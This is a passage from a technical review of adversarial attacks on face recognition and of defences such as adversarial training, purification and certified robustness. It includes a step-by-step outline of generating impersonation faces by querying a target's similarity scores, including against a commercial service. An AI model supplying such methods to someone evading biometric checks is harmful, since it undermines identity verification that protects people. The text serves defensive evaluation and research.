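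DOA greatly helped the VGGFace model, which then recognised more than 70% of people wearing the frames or stickers. But the masks still fooled four of the five retrained models more than 70% of the time. On the fifth, FaceNet, the masks' success rate fell from 100% to 24%, although DOA protected it much less well against frames and stickers.

The masks succeeded even though they gave the attacker less freedom than the stickers did. A mask has 128 coloured blocks, so the attacker chooses only 384 numbers, compared with roughly 30,000 for the stickers, which cover about a fifth of the image. Hiding the nose and mouth explains little of the masks' success, because masks computed for other models fooled the undefended models only 26% to 30% of the time.

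The coarseness of the pattern may matter more. Tong and colleagues also computed single patterns to work on 20 people at once. The masks made this way fooled the undefended models 56% to 91% of the time, compared with 2% to 62% for the spectacle frames. Large blocks of colour evidently disrupt something the models use for many faces, and training on finely patterned rectangles may not correct it. The FaceNet result shows that the network's design matters too.

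These models only had to recognise people from their training set. The attacks were also simulated digitally, which is easier than printing a pattern and wearing it in front of a camera.

### Edits to age, pose and lighting

Another family of attacks changes what the face looks like. Shapira and colleagues built one, BoundStyle, on StyleGAN3, a network that generates a face from a list of numbers called a latent code. Similar codes give similar faces, so a small change to the code might make someone look older or turn their head slightly.

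The attack first finds a code $l$ from which the generator $G$ reproduces the original photograph almost exactly. It then searches for a change $\delta$ to the code that makes the new face match the enrolled photograph $x_e$ as poorly as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\beta}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f(G(l+\delta)),\,f(x_e)\big).$$

The search works like PGD, with up to 30 steps, and shrinks $\delta$ whenever its length exceeds the budget β. This budget applies to the latent code, so it can't be compared with a budget in brightness levels. Shapira and colleagues found that the attack mainly changed people's apparent age, the lighting, the shape of the nose, the angle of the head and the width of the face.

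Their defence, StyleAT, trains on three versions of each photograph: the original, a version edited by BoundStyle, and the edited version with pixel noise of up to 24 levels added. For the ResNet model, the total loss is

$$L=0.35\,L_{\text{clean}}+0.45\,L_{\text{edited}}+0.20\,L_{\text{edited + noise}}.$$

Thirty steps per image would make training too slow, so StyleAT uses only three, which makes the attack weaker. At the largest budget, an undefended ResNet still matched 51% of pairs after three steps but only 40% after thirty.

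Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models on pairs from MS-Celeb-1M and tested them on 372 pairs from LFW and VGG-Face. They removed test images that closely resembled anyone in the training data, so the test measures protection for new people. It covers only dodging, at a threshold with a 1% false match rate.

The test also included DiffPrivate, an attack that edits faces with a diffusion model and was absent from training. The table gives results for ResNet when the attacker had full access to the defended model. The second column comes from a separate study in which 181 people judged whether an original and an edited photograph showed the same person. On unedited pairs, they answered correctly about 85% of the time.

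| Attack and budget | People who saw a match | LFW: none / DOA / StyleAT | VGG-Face: none / DOA / StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8 | 93.5 / 94.9 / 97.7 | 84.0 / 82.7 / 88.5 |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2 | 70.8 / 69.4 / 84.3 | 59.6 / 55.8 / 65.4 |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2 | 39.5 / 35.4 / 50.7 | 34.6 / 28.9 / 35.3 |
| DiffPrivate, 3 | 67.2 | 93.5 / 96.8 / 97.7 | 51.0 / 58.7 / 63.2 |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9 | 71.8 / 85.6 / 86.6 | 30.3 / 38.1 / 41.9 |
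| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0 | 33.8 / 42.6 / 47.2 | 17.4 / 16.1 / 18.1 |

*Same-person pairs still matched, in per cent.*

At the largest budgets, StyleAT gained 11.2 points on LFW against the attack it had trained on and 13.4 points against the unseen one. On VGG-Face it gained 0.7 points against each attack, which amounts to one pair of photographs. RepVGG, the other model that Shapira and colleagues defended, gained slightly more there, by 3.7 and 3.2 points.

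The largest budgets are not the best test, though, because the altered photograph may no longer look like the same person, in which case rejecting it is correct. At a BoundStyle budget of 3, people recognised the person in only a third of judgements, and even the undefended ResNet matched a larger share of pairs. StyleAT also helped on VGG-Face at smaller budgets, with a gain of 12.2 points against DiffPrivate at a budget of 3. This gain is less certain than those on LFW because the confidence intervals on VGG-Face overlap at every budget. But StyleAT outperformed the undefended ResNet at every budget of both attacks, which would be unlikely if it had no effect.

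### Why some protection carried over

Most of StyleAT's success against DiffPrivate is probably due to faint pixel noise that DiffPrivate adds alongside its visible edits, rather than to protection spreading from one kind of edit to another. Shapira and colleagues found strong evidence of this noise. JPEG compression and similar filters, which remove fine detail but don't change a person's apparent age, greatly weaken DiffPrivate but barely affect BoundStyle.

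A comparison of StyleAT with and without the noisy images in training shows how much they contributed. These are results for ResNet on LFW:

| Attack and budget | No defence | Edited images only | Edited images and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 41.7% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 38.0% | 47.2% |

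At DiffPrivate's largest budget, about 4 points of the gain come from training on edited faces and the other 9 from the noise. Against BoundStyle, adding the noise changed the results by about a point in either direction. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model on pixel noise alone, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how ordinary adversarial training would do against edited faces. They used DOA as a stand-in because it trains on hostile patterns without editing the face. DOA also helped against DiffPrivate, and on LFW it did almost as well as StyleAT, but at BoundStyle's larger budgets it left the models slightly worse than no defence.

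The same difference explains why purification had opposite effects on the two attacks. The diffusion purifier DiffPure raised the share of matched pairs by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. An artificially aged face contains little adversarial noise for the purifier to remove, and the purifier's own small changes to the face probably made matching harder.

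The purification tests used attacks computed on the undefended model. For RepVGG on LFW at the largest budget, StyleAT matched 88.9% of pairs when DiffPrivate's attacker didn't know about the defence, but only 50.0% when the attacker had full access to it. An attacker's knowledge of the defence can therefore matter as much as whether the defence was trained on that attack.

BoundStyle's edits also transfer well between models. Across seven recognition models, attacks computed on one model were on average 76% as successful against the others on LFW, and 86% as successful on VGG-Face. The figures for DiffPrivate were 43% and 68%. Unlike pixel noise, which exploits weaknesses particular to one network, a change to the face itself affects any network that processes the image. Keeping the model secret is therefore less useful against such edits.

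### Restyled faces

Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019), in *Adversarial Image Translation*, made even larger edits. They trained a network to change a face's hair, makeup or glasses so that a recogniser would mistake it for a chosen person. Each recogniser they attacked was a pretrained face network with a new final layer, trained to identify either 10 or 100 people from only 20 photographs of each.

Attackers with full access to the target model succeeded at impersonation about 90% of the time on average. Training the model on more people did not consistently raise or lower the success rate. When the attack added glasses, it succeeded 83% of the time against VGG16 trained on 10 people and 96% against VGG16 trained on 100, but for ResNet50 the rates were 93% and 86%. The attack settings also differed between the two cases.

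Restyling alone, with no attempt to mislead the recogniser, reduced the 100-person models' accuracy from about 95% on ordinary photographs to about 75% on restyled faces. But impersonation succeeds only when the model outputs one particular wrong identity, so random mistakes can't explain a success rate near 90%. The faces usually remained recognisable to people, who said in 76.6% of answers that the original and altered images showed the same person.

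About 30% of attacks worked when transferred between VGG16 and ResNet50. An attacker who could send images to the hidden model and train an imitation of it had average success rates of 69% to 89% against the 100-person models.

Kakizaki and Yoshida also compared the size of their changes with the protection that randomised smoothing can guarantee. This defence takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image and proves that no change below a certain size, the certified radius, can alter the answer. All the certified radii for the 10-person models were below 630, or about 1.6 brightness levels per pixel value. Changing someone's hair colour moved the average value by about 38 levels. That figure may be unreliable, because the figures for makeup and glasses exceed the largest change an image of that size allows. Still, turning black hair blond is clearly a much larger change than 1.6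 levels, so the proof, though still valid, doesn't cover this attack.

### Newly generated faces

An impersonator doesn't have to start from a photograph at all. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes a way to make a face that looks like someone else, perhaps of a different sex or race, but matches the victim. It works as follows:

1. The attacker collects photographs of people with a chosen attribute, such as men, and computes their embeddings. Principal component analysis then finds the 100 main directions in which the embeddings vary.
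2. A second network, which turns embeddings back into pictures, makes a face for each direction.
3. The attacker asks the target system how similar each of these 100 faces is to the victim's photograph.
4. The attacker uses the scores to mix the 100 faces' embeddings, correcting for similarities among the faces, and turns the mixture into a new face.

The mixture can't reproduce the victim's embedding exactly, but it doesn't need to. If an embedding has $d$ numbers and points in a random direction, its angle $\theta$ to the closest mixture of $k$ directions satisfies

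$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta]=\frac{k}{d}.$$

With 100 directions and 512 numbers, the typical cosine similarity is about 0.44, which is enough for a match because the attacker's own face model has a threshold of 0.24 on LFW. Against Amazon's commercial service, the attack succeeded up to 93.9% of the time at the default threshold and up to 13.7% at the much stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

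*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* also tests four of the adversarially trained models from *RobFR* and a model with certified protection against small perturbations. In the table, the strict threshold admits one false match in a thousand, and the loose threshold gives the best accuracy on LFW. In the transfer attack, the attacker generates the face without querying the target for any scores. The ranges in the table cover five attributes.

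| Model | Genuine pairs accepted, strict | Attack with scores, strict | Transfer attack, strict | Genuine pairs accepted, loose | False matches without attack, loose | Transfer attack, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace loss | 38.9% | 0% | 0.5–4.0% | 84.2% | 7.2% | 9–40% |
| PGD, CosFace loss | 28.5% | 0% | 0.2–1.2% | 84.0% | 9.7% | 7–22% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9–12.2% | 59.5% | 16.6% | 47–83% |
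| TRADES, CosFace loss | 51.9% | 0% | 0.4–2.2% | 88.5% | 8.7% | 4–20% |
| Certified model | 84.0% | 76–91% | 12–39% | 94.8% | 3.2% | 32–67% |

All four adversarially trained models resisted the score-based attack completely, but at a threshold where they also rejected between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs, which no bank or border agency could accept. At the loose threshold, they accepted most genuine pairs, and the transfer attack worked some of the time. The two models with CosFace loss still held up fairly well there, since the attack often did little better than an unaltered photograph of a stranger, but the TRADES model with ArcFace loss did not hold up. For comparison, the same transfer attack succeeded 68% to 99% of the time against an ordinary model at its own best-accuracy threshold.

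This resistance may have little to do with learning to ignore perturbations. According to the formula, a match at threshold $\tau$ needs about $512\tau^2$ directions. That is 30 directions at a threshold of 0.24, but 178 at 0.59, the threshold of the PGD model with ArcFace loss, and the attack used only 100. The formula is approximate because it assumes that embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere. Those of adversarially trained models evidently crowd together, since the TRADES model with ArcFace loss gave 16.6% of different-person pairs a similarity of at least 0.785.

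That crowding also makes the scores misleading. An attacker who mixes faces according to the target's scores assumes those scores are roughly comparable to scores from the attacker's own model. This assumption fails for the adversarially trained models, which would explain why the attack was less successful with their scores than without them. The certified model's thresholds resemble those of ordinary models, and its scores made the attack much more successful. An attacker might be able to correct for the mismatch in the adversarially trained models' scores, since the method already converts a commercial service's confidence scores into cosine similarities.

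A further experiment supports the idea that the arrangement of the embeddings matters. The researchers trained a model to work at a stricter threshold than usual, without any adversarial training. Against this model, generated faces matched the victim in 3% to 16% of attempts, compared with 97% to 100% against two ordinary models.

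## How can a claim of robustness be checked?

A low attack success rate can be misleading. The adversarially trained models rejected generated faces, but they also rejected about half or more of genuine pairs. Researchers can check a defence more carefully by attacking it as hard as they can, or by proving that no attack of a given size will work. If a model is still right on 60% of pairs under the best known attack of that size, and a proof covers 40% of pairs, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%, because a better attack may exist but cannot succeed on the pairs the proof covers.

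### What a small test can show

At the largest budget for editing faces, the ResNet that Shapira and colleagues defended with StyleAT still matched 50.7% of 216 LFW pairs. If those pairs are a random sample, the 95% interval around the result is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.507\times0.493}{216}}\approx\pm6.7\ \text{percentage points},$$

so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 44% to 57%. The undefended model matched 39.5%. If the two results were independent, the interval around the gain of 11.2 points would be about ±9.3 points. Both models faced the same pairs, so a comparison pair by pair would probably give a narrower interval. These intervals also reflect only the choice of photographs. Training the same defence again would produce a slightly different network with a slightly different score.

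A tester could use more pairs, but each one needs its own attack. Shapira and colleagues timed their BoundStyle attack at 8.3 seconds per image on one graphics processor, and the diffusion-based DiffPrivate at 79 seconds. At those speeds, testing one model at one budget would take roughly this long:

| Pairs | 95% interval near 50% | BoundStyle | DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | ±6.7 points | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
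| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 2.3 hours | 22 hours |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 points | 7 hours | 2.7 days |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 23 hours | 9 days |

False matches are rare, so measuring them takes even more pairs. Suppose a model makes no false matches on 3,000 pairs of different people. A model with an actual false match rate of 0.1% would still get this result about 5% of the time, since $0.999^{3000}\approx0.05$. The test therefore only shows that the rate is probably below 0.1%. To support the rate of 1 in 10,000 that NIST suggests for phones, a tester would need about 30,000 pairs without an error. Comparing unaltered pairs takes little computation, but many of them reuse the same photographs, so they give less information than the same number of independent pairs.

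### Thresholds and clean errors

A tester should set the match threshold on unaltered photographs, at a false match rate the operator would accept, and then keep it fixed, because the choice of threshold can change the results a great deal. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* tested one recognition model on the same collection of faces at three thresholds, each chosen for best accuracy on a different benchmark. One version of the attack succeeded 73% of the time at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.227, 88% at 0.189 and 90% at 0.177. Thresholds chosen for best accuracy also don't give a fixed false match rate. For another model in the same study, the false match rate at the best threshold was 0.00% on LFW and 0.87% on AgeDB, where the photographs show people at different ages.

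Shapira and colleagues used the better practice of fixing the threshold on unaltered LFW pairs, but they allowed a false match rate of 1%, which is 100 times the rate NIST suggests for phones. At the stricter threshold needed for phones, their defended models would match fewer of the attacked pairs.

Attack success also means little when a model makes many errors without an attack. Suppose model A accepts 99 of 100 genuine pairs, and 60 of those 99 after a dodging attack. Model B accepts 62 of the 100, and 55 of those 62 after the attack. The attack succeeds against 39% of the pairs that A first accepted and 11% of those that B first accepted. A still accepts more genuine pairs than B under attack, and many more without one, even though B has the lower attack success rate. A model that rejected everyone would also be safe from impersonation. A fair report therefore gives genuine matches and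 false matches before the attack alongside the results after it.

### Familiar faces

Results will also look too good if people in the test were in the training data, because the defence may not protect strangers as well. A developer could measure the difference by running the same attack on new photographs of people from the training set and on photographs of strangers.

Comparing lists of names can miss people who appear in both the training and test data, because two collections may label the same person differently. Shapira and colleagues instead used a face recogniser to drop any test image that resembled a training image more closely than a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. But they trained on 52,269 pairs, or up to about 104,500 images. At that rate, a stranger's photograph would match about ten of them by chance, on average. The filter probably discarded many people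 who were not in the training data, leaving faces that differ unusually strongly from the training faces. This makes overlap unlikely, but the remaining people may not be typical of travellers or phone users.

The mix of people in a test set matters even when none of them appear in the training data. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* also reports an ordinary PGD attack with 20 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. It succeeded on 26.4% of LFW images but on 89.9% of images from FairFace, a collection balanced by race and sex. More than three-quarters of the photographs in LFW show white people, and the same is true of MS1MV3, a common training set. The model may have learned less about other faces, although LFW and FairFace also differ in other ways. With a budget of 0.75, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on both, so a test at that budget alone would not have shown the difference.

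### Is the attack strong enough?

One simple check is to confirm that robust accuracy never rises as the attack budget grows. Shapira and colleagues' attacks on the undefended ResNet passed this check, because the model matched fewer LFW pairs at each larger BoundStyle budget.

The tester should also add steps until the results stop changing. BoundStyle gained nothing beyond 30 steps and DiffPrivate nothing beyond 70. Stopping early can make a weak model look safe. When Shapira and colleagues gave DiffPrivate only six seconds per image, the undefended ResNet matched 98.6% of pairs, even with no limit on the size of the edits. After a full run at the largest budget, it matched only 33.8%. Extra steps may not help if a filter hides or distorts the gradient, so the tester still needs an adaptive attack.

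*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) presents RobFace, a set of altered face images computed in advance and selected so that results on them closely track those of full attacks on several recognition systems. The alterations include small perturbations, accessories and everyday changes to the picture. A tester only has to run the system on these images, without access to its internals, which is more than 200 times faster than running the attacks. A developer could cheat by training on the published images, so Zhang and Sun provide a way to vary the set using a secret number. RobFace seems well suited to comparing successive versions of a product, but a good score can't rule out an attack designed for that product.

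NIST's public tests of recognition algorithms are the closest thing to an official check, but their main accuracy figures come from unperturbed photographs. NIST has separately tested software that detects masks or printed photographs held up to a camera, and software that detects morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces. None of these tests measure the smallest pixel change that defeats a particular recogniser, so the large fall in errors that NIST measured between 2017 and 2023 is not evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations.

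### A certificate for embeddings

To prove robustness, a developer needs a limit on how far any perturbation can move an embedding. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers the network produces before the system scales it to length one. The network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input:

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2.$$

If $h(x)$ has length $L$ and the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most $r$, the new output must lie within a ball of radius $r$ around the old one. Seen from the origin, the directions furthest from $h(x)$ just touch the edge of this ball. Each forms a right-angled triangle in which $L$ is the longest side and $r$ is the side opposite the angle at the origin. So, as long as $r$ is smaller than $L$, the perturbation can turn the embedding by at most

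$$\arcsin\frac{r}{L}.$$

The angle to the reference photograph's embedding can't change by more than this. If the pair starts $m$ degrees from the match threshold, with $m$ no more than 90, the decision can't change while

$$r<L\sin m.$$

The same formula covers dodging and impersonation. Suppose the threshold is 73 degrees, about that of the public ArcFace model, and a genuine pair is 53 degrees apart, so the margin is 20 degrees. If $L=2$, the certified radius is $2\times0.342$, or about 0.68, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

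This certificate wouldn't cover raising all 37,632 values in a small colour face by one brightness level, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.76. It would still be worth having, because the median perturbation needed to dodge ArcFace in *RobFR* had an ℓ2 norm of about 0.60 on the same scale. But covering every change of up to 8 levels per value would take a radius of 6.1, and with a margin of 20 degrees the output would need a length of about 18 to reach that radius.

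Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, proved the corresponding result for open-set recognition, which they describe as the first of its kind. They showed that a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm is certifiably robust, with a certified radius proportional to the length of its output, as in the formula above. Most earlier certificates relied on a classifier's scores for a fixed list of categories.

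A 1-Lipschitz network can still have uselessly small certificates. Paik and colleagues got very small radii with the usual kind of face recognition training, and had to develop another training method to get large ones. This is probably because losses such as ArcFace's depend only on angles, so they don't train the network to produce long outputs. For an output of length 0.1 and a margin of 20 degrees, the radius would be 0.034, equivalent to changing every pixel value by less than a twentieth of a level. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such methods, describes the same problem in classifiers, where the radius depends on the gap between the two highest scores. Unless training widens that gap, the certificates are correct but close to zero.

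### Building the limit into the network

Most networks are not 1-Lipschitz, and the most they can stretch a perturbation is hard to calculate. Zhang and Sun point out that finding this limit exactly is computationally intractable even for a two-layer network, and that estimating it around a single image often takes minutes. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers is easy but can greatly overestimate the limit for the whole network. If each of 50 layers can stretch distances by up to 20%, the product is about 9,100, and the certified radius shrinks by that factor even if no real perturbation grows nearly so much.

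Developers can avoid this by using only layers that never increase distances, such as rotations, since a chain of such layers can't increase them either. *LipNeXt* builds image classifiers this way and scales them to billions of parameters, so certificates of this kind are no longer confined to small networks. Another option is to train a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate an existing model. *LipSim* (2023) does this with the embeddings of DreamSim, an ordinary model that judges how similar two images look. A developer could try the same with a face model.

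If a network's design limits how much its output can change when an image changes, that limit holds for every possible image, including photographs of people who were not in the training data. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee. The training data still matter because they determine the length of the output vectors for new people and how far new pairs lie from the threshold. A network trained on few faces could have valid certificates that are too small to be useful.

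The guarantee is weaker when training only encourages the network to stay within the limit. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds random noise to training images and penalises the network whenever its output changes too much. The paper measures how often the network still exceeds the limit and calls the resulting radius empirical. Violations could be more common on faces unlike those in the training set, where a face recogniser most needs the guarantee.

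Even a valid certificate covers only small changes to the image that reaches the recognition network. If a perturbation makes the face detector draw a slightly different box, the crop may change by far more than the certified radius. Generated faces also lie far outside the radius, so the certified model tested in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* could accept most of those made using its scores without contradicting its proof. Four of the five researchers who wrote Paik and colleagues' paper were on the team that ran this test. The certified model's clean accuracy at its loose threshold was about 96%, compared with 85% to 91% for the adversarially trained models in *RobFR*.

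### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, works with any existing network and needs no special layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for classifiers. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

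$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered images and provably right on 49% under any perturbation up to that size. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

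Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, extended the idea to categories absent from training. Instead of counting answers, they average the embeddings of the noisy copies:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\eta)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the noise. A small perturbation barely changes the range of noisy images that the network sees, so it barely changes the average. Because every embedding $f$ has length one, the average can move at most $K=\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, or about $0.80/\sigma$, times as far as the image.

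The system stores a prototype for each category, the average embedding of its few reference images, and chooses the prototype closest to $g(x)$. Call the two closest prototypes $c_1$ and $c_2$. The decision changes when $g(x)$ crosses the boundary halfway between them, which lies at a distance of

$$\gamma=\frac{\|g(x)-c_2\|^2-\|g(x)-c_1\|^2}{2\|c_2-c_1\|}.$$

The certified radius is $\gamma/K$, where $\gamma$ is the distance from $g(x)$ to the decision boundary. Pautov and colleagues' published formula for $\gamma$ squares the distance between the prototypes in the denominator, apparently by mistake. If $g(x)$ coincides with $c_1$ and the prototypes are 0.5 apart, the boundary is 0.25 away, but the formula gives 0.5. Their description of the algorithm repeats the error. If their code does too, the certificates could be too large whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

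The same reasoning gives a certificate for comparing two photographs. By the triangle argument above, the decision can't change while the perturbation is smaller than $\|g(x)\|\sin m/K$. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, an average embedding of length 0.8 and a margin of 20 degrees, this radius is only 0.086, about an eighth of the radius in the 1-Lipschitz example. The noise's standard deviation is already 64 brightness levels, and adding more noise would reduce $K$ but also make faces harder to tell apart.

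Pautov and colleagues tested birds and everyday objects, not faces. For the birds, they trained on 100 species and tested on 100 others, which resembles recognising people absent from training. The bird tests also show how much computing a certificate needs:

| Noisy copies per batch | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.5 seconds |
| 100,000 | 4.7 seconds |

These times are for a small network on a data-centre graphics processor. A modern face recogniser would need more computation for each copy, which could be a problem for a phone or a busy gate. The system keeps adding copies until it can identify the closest prototype, up to a limit of 500,000. In the reported tests, it returned no answer for 1.2% to 3.8% of images.

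Because the system estimates the average from a finite number of copies, its guarantee can occasionally be wrong. With Pautov and colleagues' settings and five candidates, the chance of overstating the radius is at most about 0.6%. The allowance for error grows with the number of candidates, so a watch list of thousands would need stricter settings and more copies. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) reduce a similar allowance for classifiers by treating all the unlikely categories as one group. They also obtain larger radii by accounting for how smooth the original network already is. Even so, they report that smoothed classifiers have usually withstood larger attacks than their certificates guaranteed.

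None of these certificates covers changes in lighting or in a person's apparent age. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the noise to a face generator's latent code instead of to the pixels. A proof of that kind could cover every edit the generator can make within a set budget, but no others.
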